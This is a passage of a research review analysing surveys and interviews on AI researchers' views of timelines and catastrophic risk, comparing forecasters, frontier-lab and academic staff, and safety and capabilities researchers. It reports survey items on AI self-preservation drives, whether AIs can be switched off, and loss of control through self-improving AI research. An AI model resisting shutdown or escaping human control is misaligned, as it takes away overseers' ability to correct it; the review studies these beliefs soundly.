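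Armstrong then compared the predictions by the type of person who made them, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his figures:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

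The groups' forecasts clearly differ. Researchers who worked specifically on general AI gave dates closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, and people outside all three groups gave much later dates. The data are very sparse and don't show which group was more accurate. Still, nobody should keep citing the original finding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeated it in 2026 without the correction. RAND, the research organisation that published this review, had language models write most of the first draft and had researchers check the facts.

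The argument about feedback still holds, because it didn't depend on the faulty comparison. But it applies to forecasters too, since no superforecaster has found out whether they were right about human-level AI.

### What trained forecasters have proved

What forecasters do have is a record on other questions. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community launched a forecasting tournament on political and economic events, and Tetlock's team entered thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them to work together. They became more accurate instead of slipping back towards the average, which suggests that skill played a part as well as luck. The usual measure in such tournaments is the Brier score. In its simplest form, for $N$ yes-or-no questions, it is

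$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Machine learning researchers as a group have no comparable record.

Part of the skill is handling probabilities consistently. If an event has a chance $f$ of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

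$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A 1% annual risk compounds to 63.4% over a century, not the 100% people get by adding up the years or the 1% they get by averaging them. Tetlock and colleagues expected forecasters who understood this to do better over long periods, though two errors can cancel out. Training in how risk compounds would probably also help the AI researchers whose dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 17 years when AI Impacts changed the answer format.

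There is little evidence that forecasters beat experts, as opposed to amateurs. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews every study the research consultancy Arb could find that compared the two. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. A popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% is wrong. The entry that beat the analysts used a sophisticated method to combine forecasts from a much larger pool of people, and some of its advantage came from the method. A plain average of the forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

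Forecasters have proved themselves mainly on well-defined questions that resolve fairly soon, and success at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting human-level AI, let alone extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds "no empirical basis" for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI.

One possible solution is to find people with both machine learning expertise and forecasting skill. The Arb reviewers suspect that expertise helps more in a field as complex as machine learning, because predicting how models improve with scale requires understanding how they work. They suggest recruiting competent machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and selecting the best by their results, though they have only 40% confidence in the idea. Warren Hatch of the forecasting company Good Judgment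 replied that forecasters and experts do best when they work together. Either approach would need AI questions that resolve within a year or two, and whoever did best on them would still be untested on longer-term questions.

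## Whether frontier-lab and academic researchers disagree

The large surveys find almost no difference between company and university researchers in their views on the risk of catastrophe. But "industry" in these surveys means any company, from OpenAI to a firm that sells stock-control software, so the results are weak evidence about frontier labs. The studies that definitely include frontier-lab staff are small sets of interviews. They suggest that frontier-lab and academic researchers do disagree, though more about how AI research will develop than about how likely a disaster is.

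### Companies and universities in the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues report that industry and academic respondents to the 2023 round of ESPAI gave the same median probability of an extinction-level outcome, 5%. The table shows each group's median for each of the five outcomes in the question about the long-run impact of HLMI. Because these are medians, the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Long-run impact of HLMI (2023) | Industry | Academia |
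|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% |

Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about the good outcomes, and the two groups gave identical medians for the bad ones.

Equal medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because so many people answer exactly 5%. If 35% of industry respondents and 49% of academics had given extinction at least a 10% chance, the two groups would disagree substantially, but both medians could still be 5%. Grace and colleagues report only medians for the two groups, so their breakdown can't rule out a gap like this.

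They don't give HLMI dates by employer either, but they did use public information to identify the gender, region, seniority and type of employer of a random sample of 369 respondents. They then checked whether these predicted beliefs about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. Most showed no statistically significant association. The exceptions they mention are gender and region. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. So where researchers studied as undergraduates seems to predict their timelines better than whether they now work for a company. Still, a sample of a few hundred people could easily miss a difference of several years between types of employer.

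The bigger problem is that frontier-lab staff make up only part of "industry". Suppose one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier lab. Suppose also that these people put the chance of extinction at 36% on average, while everybody else, in companies and universities alike, puts it at 16%. (All of these numbers are invented.) The industry average would be

$$0.1 \times 36 + 0.9 \times 16 = 18,$$

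or only two points above the academic average, even though frontier-lab staff were 20 points above it. The medians might not differ at all. So the 2023 results are decent evidence that working for a company makes little difference in itself to a researcher's estimate of extinction risk. They are very weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, especially as people in industry were less likely to take the survey in the first place.

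### An apparent split in the 2022 data

The previous round, in 2022, seems to have produced different results. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reanalyzed that round and found that academics were significantly more concerned than industry researchers about existential risk. But industry researchers were significantly more concerned about humans being unable to control AI, and they expected HLMI somewhat sooner. The post doesn't define "industry", which presumably again means any company.

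The two findings about risk could both be true. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause an extinction-level outcome. Someone who mainly fears that a government will use AI to disempower everyone else could rate the overall risk high and the risk of losing control low. If academics tend to think like this and industry researchers don't, the two groups disagree about what the danger is.

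However, the samples are too small to support this. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general extinction question, and a different 162 answered the one about control. To see how much chance could do with numbers like these, suppose that 110 of the people who answered one question were academics and 40 worked in industry, and that answers within each group had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

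$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{110} + \frac{25^2}{40}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

The usual margin of error is about nine points, so chance could easily produce a smaller gap. Nine points is more than half the average answer to the general question in 2023, which was about 16%. With the same spread of answers, a survey would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. Each group would then be well over twice the size of the entire sample that answered the general question.

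The post compares the share of each group that gave at least 5%, rather than the averages, and shares are even less precise in samples of this size. If about half of each invented group gave at least 5%, the standard error of the difference would be about nine points, so the gap would have to reach about 18 points to be significant by the usual standard. The error bars in the post's charts show one standard error each. For groups of 110 and 40, two such bars stop overlapping once the gap reaches about 13 points, so a reader could see two clearly separate bars when the difference isn't statistically significant.

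The author also compared respondents by experience, undergraduate continent, technical specialty, and how much thought they had given to HLMI and to its effects on society. Including employer, that makes six ways of dividing respondents, and the charts cover four questions, for a total of 24 comparisons. About one of these should look significant by chance even if none of the groups really differ.

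The gap between academia and industry could partly reflect a difference in experience. Researchers with five years' experience or less thought HLMI riskier than their seniors did, and many university researchers are PhD students. The author says that nobody has examined the analysis rigorously and offers it only as a rough guide.

The industry and academic medians were the same in 2023, when nearly nine times as many people answered the general extinction question. That doesn't strictly refute the reanalysis, because medians and shares are different measures, but it's a good reason not to rely on the split. The finding about timelines is slightly more credible, because more people answered the HLMI question in 2022 (461) and interviews with frontier-lab staff also suggest that people in labs expect shorter timelines.

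### What each group worries about most

The largest comparison of company and university researchers comes from the UCL survey of summer 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or the public sector. As in ESPAI, the industry respondents could work at any company, not just a frontier lab.

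The open question about their greatest worry drew 3,718 answers. The team read them and sorted them into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. According to Karanam, who did most of the sorting, this share was much the same in academia and industry.

The survey's headline figure of 3% depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient AI, 1.6% about unspecified dangers, and 1.0% about humans losing their agency or sense of meaning. Counting all of these as worries about advanced AI would raise the figure to about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers belong to more than one category. Even the most common single worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. The team's main point still holds with a broader count, because about a quarter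 of the answers concerned people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or uncritically.

Company and university researchers differed on a few subjects. Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers, while jobs were the main worry of 9% and 7%, respectively. About 2% of university researchers named the environment, compared with almost no company researchers. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar shares of both groups thought that most people don't understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

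The result about hype is statistically strong enough to take seriously, even though the team had dozens of categories to compare. It is a little surprising, since AI companies are supposed to be the source of the hype. Perhaps most of the industry researchers work for ordinary firms, whose managers and customers expect too much of AI. This explanation fits another result from the whole sample, in which 10% of the people who doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who thought it was inevitable. If the industry researchers had mostly thought AGI was inevitable, as frontier-lab staff often do, they should have named hype less often than academics did. The UCL industry group is therefore probably a poor stand-in for the staff of frontier labs.

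O'Donovan and colleagues report no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on what AI companies may use to train their models. In the UCL data, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator. Tech Brew presented academics as stricter on this question, which the data don't really support.

Beliefs about AGI divided the sample much more clearly than employers did. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable and a quarter didn't. Among those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Tech Brew pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, so some respondents may have changed their minds since.

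### Why a top worry isn't a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a "corrective" to the attention that existential risk receives. But a count of main worries can rank people in the opposite order from a survey of probabilities.

Researchers' main worries about AI don't always show how likely they think extinction is. For example, an imaginary researcher, Anna, might put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% but name misinformation as her main worry. Another, Ben, might put the chance at 1% but name extinction, because he thinks society can cope with AI's other harms. A count of main worries would include only Ben as concerned about existential risk, even though Anna's estimate is ten times as high as his.

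Karanam found that the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry was about equal in academia and industry, but this doesn't show that the two groups agree on its probability. The same small share of each group could name extinction even if most lab employees put the risk at 20% and most academics put it at 2%. A large difference in the shares wouldn't have shown that the groups disagree on the probability, either.

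O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They think ESPAI's approach treats AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. An open question has the advantage of not suggesting an answer, so if the survey never mentions extinction, anyone who brings it up must have thought of it herself. Wording also has large effects on ESPAI's dates, which is a good reason to doubt that respondents have precise forecasts in mind.

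Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she replies that governments have to act on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own. She also thinks that even rough probabilities can correct the false impression that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She is right that a ranking of risks can't replace these estimates, because someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs some idea of how likely it is, not just the knowledge that most researchers worry more about misinformation.

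### Interviews about automating AI research

Because interviewers can choose whom to approach, they can reach frontier-lab staff much more easily than a mass email to conference authors can. Most of the relevant interviews are about whether AI systems will take over AI research, which could make AI progress much faster and so shorten timelines.

The earlier studies were too small to compare employers. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen (2024) spoke to eight people from companies, nonprofits and universities, but he doesn't say whether any of them worked at a frontier lab. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. All eight thought progress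 would come mainly from automating engineering tasks such as coding and debugging, so they disagreed mostly about when AI would be good enough at these. The pessimists' forecast already looks doubtful. One called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit, but less than 18 months later Amodei said that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* covered similar questions with five researchers.

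A more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), does allow a comparison. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, which the study defines as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four others had previously worked at one, nine were academics ranging from PhD students to professors, and five worked for other companies or nonprofits.

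The clearest difference was over the path to automated AI research. Most of the frontier-lab researchers thought steady improvement would be enough. One expected that a model very good at coding would need only a little more work before it could do machine learning research better than people. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the whole field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. The former lab staff had mixed views.

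The two sides agreed about more than this suggests. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. So researchers in labs and universities can see much the same difficulties and still disagree about whether ordinary progress will overcome them.

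Frontier-lab researchers also talk about AI improving itself much more than academics do. Every participant at a frontier lab had thought about it and reported regular discussions at work, which some said their leaders encouraged. Academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher suspected that academics were afraid of losing funding.

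The disagreement about risk is less clear. Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, later described this as a worry of researchers at top AI companies, but at least four of the nine academics must have shared it, since only five participants didn't. Still, those who expressed little concern were largely academics. The study reports no estimates of the probability of extinction for either group.

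There were exceptions on both sides. A professor said he saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student. A frontier-lab researcher thought people were wrong to imagine a sudden breakthrough, since AI was already speeding up research gradually. Another lab researcher thought AI research might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

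### How far the interviews can be trusted

Seven lab researchers and nine academics make a very small sample. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers had seen a clear path, compared with three of the nine academics (these numbers are also invented). If lab staff and academics in general held the same views, a split at least that lopsided would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Field and colleagues didn't choose their participants at random either. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops (several on similar topics), and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The academics had therefore probably thought more about automated AI research than most academics have, so the study may overstate how engaged universities are with the idea. The personal contacts came partly from a training programme for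 safety researchers, so the lab staff may have been more worried than most people in their jobs.

The exact counts are also slightly uncertain. The study used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the interviews into categories for the charts. In the study's summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models for internal use, but in a chart on nearly the same question, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but a difference of a few people matters when each group is this small.

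Participants' descriptions of their colleagues are weaker evidence than their own opinions. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible, and others described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. If they're right, part of the gap between labs and universities may reflect a difference between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. But in ESPAI, researchers who studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than other researchers did. The two accounts may be compatible, because the professor was partly describing reactions on the social network Weibo, and someone can expect HLMI soon without expecting an explosion afterwards.

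The same caution applies to the claim that academics dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts presented some ESPAI respondents with the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. When AI Impacts asked directly about the chance of a dramatic acceleration in the first two years after HLMI, the median answer was lower, at 20%. These answers suggest that the field as a whole doesn't dismiss the idea. The surveys were anonymous and some respondents worked for companies, but many academics probably take the possibility more seriously in private than they would in front of colleagues.

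## Whether safety researchers and capabilities researchers disagree

Safety researchers worry about catastrophe a good deal more than AI researchers in general do. It is much harder to tell whether they also worry more than capabilities researchers at frontier labs. The surveys that report safety researchers' views separately either compare them with academics and industry staff of every kind or have no comparison group. The evidence here on the labs themselves consists of signatures and personal statements, in which capabilities and safety researchers often express similar views.

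### How safety researchers differ from academics and industry staff

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, groups 111 AI experts by the work they do. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

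Respondents described themselves as academic researchers (66%), industry engineers or researchers (16%), safety researchers or professionals (9%), or something else (8%). "Capabilities researcher" wasn't an option, so the survey compares safety researchers with everyone else. The groups are also smaller than the total suggests. The exact percentages fit a total of 86 people but not 111, and every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so apparently only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry rated the statements in the table below.

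The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
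| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |
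| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the safety researchers are 1.7 points below the academics. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so with seven safety researchers and about 55 academics the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$1.19 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{55}} \approx 0.48.$$

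The gap is about three and a half times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few people. But the calculation assumes that the seven are a random sample of safety researchers, and they are not, because they all came from a single fellowship. Safety researchers who work at frontier labs, or who came to the subject by another route, may well answer differently.

Safety and capabilities researchers hardly differ on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differ a lot on whether people could still switch such systems off. Safety researchers are also more likely to think existing methods can produce AGI, so part of their greater concern may come from expecting it sooner.

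The survey is also weak evidence about frontier labs. Its industry respondents were the most doubtful that existing methods would lead to AGI, with an average of 2.29, but most of the frontier-lab researchers whom Field and colleagues later interviewed thought steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research. As in the larger surveys, the industry respondents probably worked mostly at ordinary companies.

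Field also asked when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". The industry group was more divided, and about 36% of it (presumably five of the 14) preferred rapid development. Field found little consensus within any group. Answers correlated with beliefs about control. People who thought AGI should come soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it.

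From patterns like this he concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. These beliefs tend to go together, but many people don't fit either description. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since someone can believe that the most alarming warnings go too far and still want colleagues to take the danger seriously.

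### Who knows the safety literature

Field measured how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. The alignment problem was the best known, though 33% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. That share was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Academics knew the last three ideas slightly less well than the whole sample. Safety researchers knew these ideas better than the other groups but were somewhat weaker on standard machine learning.

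In the survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and about 16% more knew a little about it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept at all, which makes the ignorance sound worse than it was.

Researchers can also know an idea without recognising the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, which practically everyone who trains a model does. Similarly, only 37% knew even a little about "instrumental convergence" by name, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what the concept predicts.

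The most quoted finding is that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was fairly weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

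A handful of safety researchers could produce a correlation of that size by themselves. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the sample are safety researchers, who differ from everybody else by $d_x$ standard deviations in familiarity and by $d_y$ in opinion. Even if familiarity and opinion had no connection within either group, the whole sample would show a correlation of

$$r = p(1-p)\,d_x\,d_y.$$

Safety researchers made up about 8% of those who rated the statements, and their average on this one was about 1.5 standard deviations below everybody else's. If they were two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence (an assumption, but not a wild one), the correlation would be

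$$0.08 \times 0.92 \times 2 \times (-1.5) \approx -0.22.$$

Field found almost exactly that, so his result may show little more than that safety researchers know their field and worry about its subject. It doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, especially since the short readings he gave respondents barely changed their answers.

### Older polls of people who work on AI risk

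Two polls from before ChatGPT show how widely opinion varied among safety researchers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, polled about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes. Forty-four people (38%) responded.

Bensinger asked respondents how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, for each of two reasons. For too little technical safety research, the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

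Answers varied widely by employer. On the second question, the mean was 80% among MIRI staff and 21% among OpenAI staff. Only five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, but leaving them out lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. The difference between these two groups working on AI risk was far larger than any difference between companies and universities in the ESPAI results.

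Bensinger also compared technical researchers with people who worked on strategy and governance. Among respondents from the research groups he had in mind, ten of the 15 technical safety researchers gave a probability above 10% on the first question, as did one of the four who did only strategy work, though four people are too few to support a conclusion. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations would go above 10%, so even someone who knew the field well overestimated how worried his own colleagues were.

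Clarke, Carlier and Schuett carried out a slightly larger poll in August 2020 and published it the following year. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. When respondents were asked to assume that people in the effective altruism movement and related communities would do no more work on AI safety and governance, the median rose to 25%. Many respondents seem to have thought that their own community was greatly reducing the danger.

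Respondents to the poll disagreed about how AI might cause a catastrophe. The poll described five scenarios, including a single hostile superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse, and respondents estimated how likely each would be if a catastrophe happened. Every scenario got a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent gave a 50% probability to misaligned AI systems gaining control. Respondents typically rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

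Bensinger's question covers far more than ESPAI's extinction-level outcome, so the 30% from his survey and the 5% median from the 2023 round of ESPAI don't show that safety researchers think the risk is six times as high. A future in which humanity flourished for a million years but achieved only a small part of what it could have might count as "drastically less" value. One respondent said that his answer was a compromise between this reading and one in which we destroy the world, and that his number would be lower for the second. Another gave 50% but said that a narrower reading would bring it down to about 15%. Clarke and his colleagues also counted futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently far short of its potential.

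Differences in respondents, answer format and timing further weaken the comparison. Some of Bensinger's respondents knew that he thought the risk was high, which may have influenced who replied and what they said. Clarke and his colleagues offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Both polls also came before the AI progress that ESPAI's respondents had seen by 2023.

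Even ignoring all this, the two polls had different results. The median in Clarke's poll was 10%, the same as the median among ordinary AI researchers on ESPAI's general question in 2024, while the median in Bensinger's was three times as high. Much of the apparent gap between safety researchers and the rest of the field depends on which safety researchers are surveyed and which questions they are asked.

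### What frontier-lab employees signed

The most visible evidence from inside the labs is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. It warns of "a real risk" that AI research, once automated, will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would make a coordinated slowdown possible, but the statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It also doesn't mention extinction or give any probabilities.

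The statement's page listed 1,171 signatories in July. CBS News later reported more than 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Concern about the speed of automated AI research extends beyond safety teams. Many of the best-known signatories lead model development, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer and OpenAI's chief research officer. Dario Amodei also signed. Other signatories work on safety, such as Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk.

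These names come from the 20 that the page shows first, and they are hardly typical of more than a thousand employees. Job titles don't always show who works on safety and who works on capabilities. Several signatories call themselves "member of technical staff", which could describe someone who trains models or someone who tests them for dangerous behaviour.

Even a complete list of signatories' jobs wouldn't show which group was more worried, unless one also knew how many people in each group hadn't signed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the companies employed 1,000 safety researchers and 9,000 capabilities researchers, and that 50% of the first group and 9% of the second signed. Capabilities researchers would account for 810 signatures and safety researchers for 500, even though safety researchers were more than five times as likely to sign.

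The other 8,690 employees in this example could have had many reasons for not signing. Some would disagree with the statement, while others would never have seen it, would dislike government involvement or would think the request too weak. Some might fear for their careers, though this explanation is less convincing at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed. A few people there may have felt some pressure to sign.

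The signatories' comments suggest they didn't all sign for the same reason. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and says people must coordinate to survive. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, speaks more mildly of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Laura Weidinger of Google argues that if AI will transform society as much as electricity did, people should introduce it deliberately. A researcher could sign this statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

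### Coxon and Hubinger

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he made a much stronger claim than the statement does. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces these remarks and others from his interviews. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" and expected the next year or two to be decisive.

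If Coxon is right, public statements make frontier-lab staff look calmer than they are. His testimony deserves some weight because he worked on pretraining, so worrying about safety wasn't his job. He also had little to gain from exaggerating Anthropic's importance because, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left after four months, before he was entitled to any of his shares.

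Those four months are also a weakness, because they limit how many of his Anthropic colleagues he can have known well. Most of his three years at the two companies must have been at OpenAI, where he says "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone, unless he meant only some of them. Frightened people are also more likely to confide in a colleague who shares their fear.

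Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. It isn't clear whom he meant by "we", and the colleagues he knows best presumably do safety work. Hubinger, a safety researcher, and Coxon, a former capabilities researcher, agree that the danger is real, but they may not agree on its size. Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is compatible with almost any probability, and Hubinger's figure covers several more years.

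Both men distinguish between today's systems and future ones. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. A colleague could share their view of current models and still disagree with them about future ones, because she doubts that AI will soon improve itself or expects researchers to solve alignment first.

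Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has expressed a milder version of the same concern. CBS News quotes him as writing in September 2026 that the present "calls for extreme caution", partly because it is becoming harder to tell how capable AI systems are. He is in charge of making them more capable, so his statement is further evidence that people on the capabilities side can be worried. But the views of three named people don't establish what thousands of their colleagues think. An anonymous poll of everyone at one lab, with each person's job recorded, would be far more informative than resignations.

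### Where the line runs

Across machine learning as a whole, views on AI risk seem to differ partly by job type. The safety researchers in Field's sample were much more concerned about catastrophe than the academics and industry staff, and the gap is too wide to dismiss as chance. Some of it must exist because people who were already worried chose to work on safety, and it is uncertain how much would remain in a proper sample of safety researchers.

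Within the frontier labs, views on AI risk more likely divide by company than by job type. The heads of research at several companies have publicly endorsed a warning about losing control of AI, and Coxon, who trained models, sounded at least as alarmed as Hubinger. Coxon himself contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. Bensinger's poll also found a large difference between organisations, although all of his respondents worked on AI risk. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic may have more in common with the safety team there than with a capabilities researcher elsewhere. This is a guess from thin evidence, and safety staff could still be several times as likely as their colleagues to be alarmed about AI.

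People who agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one, but he believes the company "is trying its best", and he has stayed. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He left anyway because he thought the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

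## Whether a researcher's subfield predicts their views

A researcher's specialty could easily shape her views on AI. Someone who trains language models has watched them improve at one task after another, while a roboticist may have spent the same years working on basic tasks such as getting a robot to pick up a cup. If specialty does shape views, some apparent differences between employers may reflect their researchers' specialties.

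Surveys rarely report results by subfield, so most of the evidence compares people who attended or published at different conferences. This evidence suggests that researchers' timelines are similar across conferences, but there is too little of it to show whether specialty affects their views on catastrophe.

### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

The oldest useful comparison is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 replies. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. This definition sets a much lower bar than ESPAI's, so its predicted dates aren't comparable with those from later surveys.

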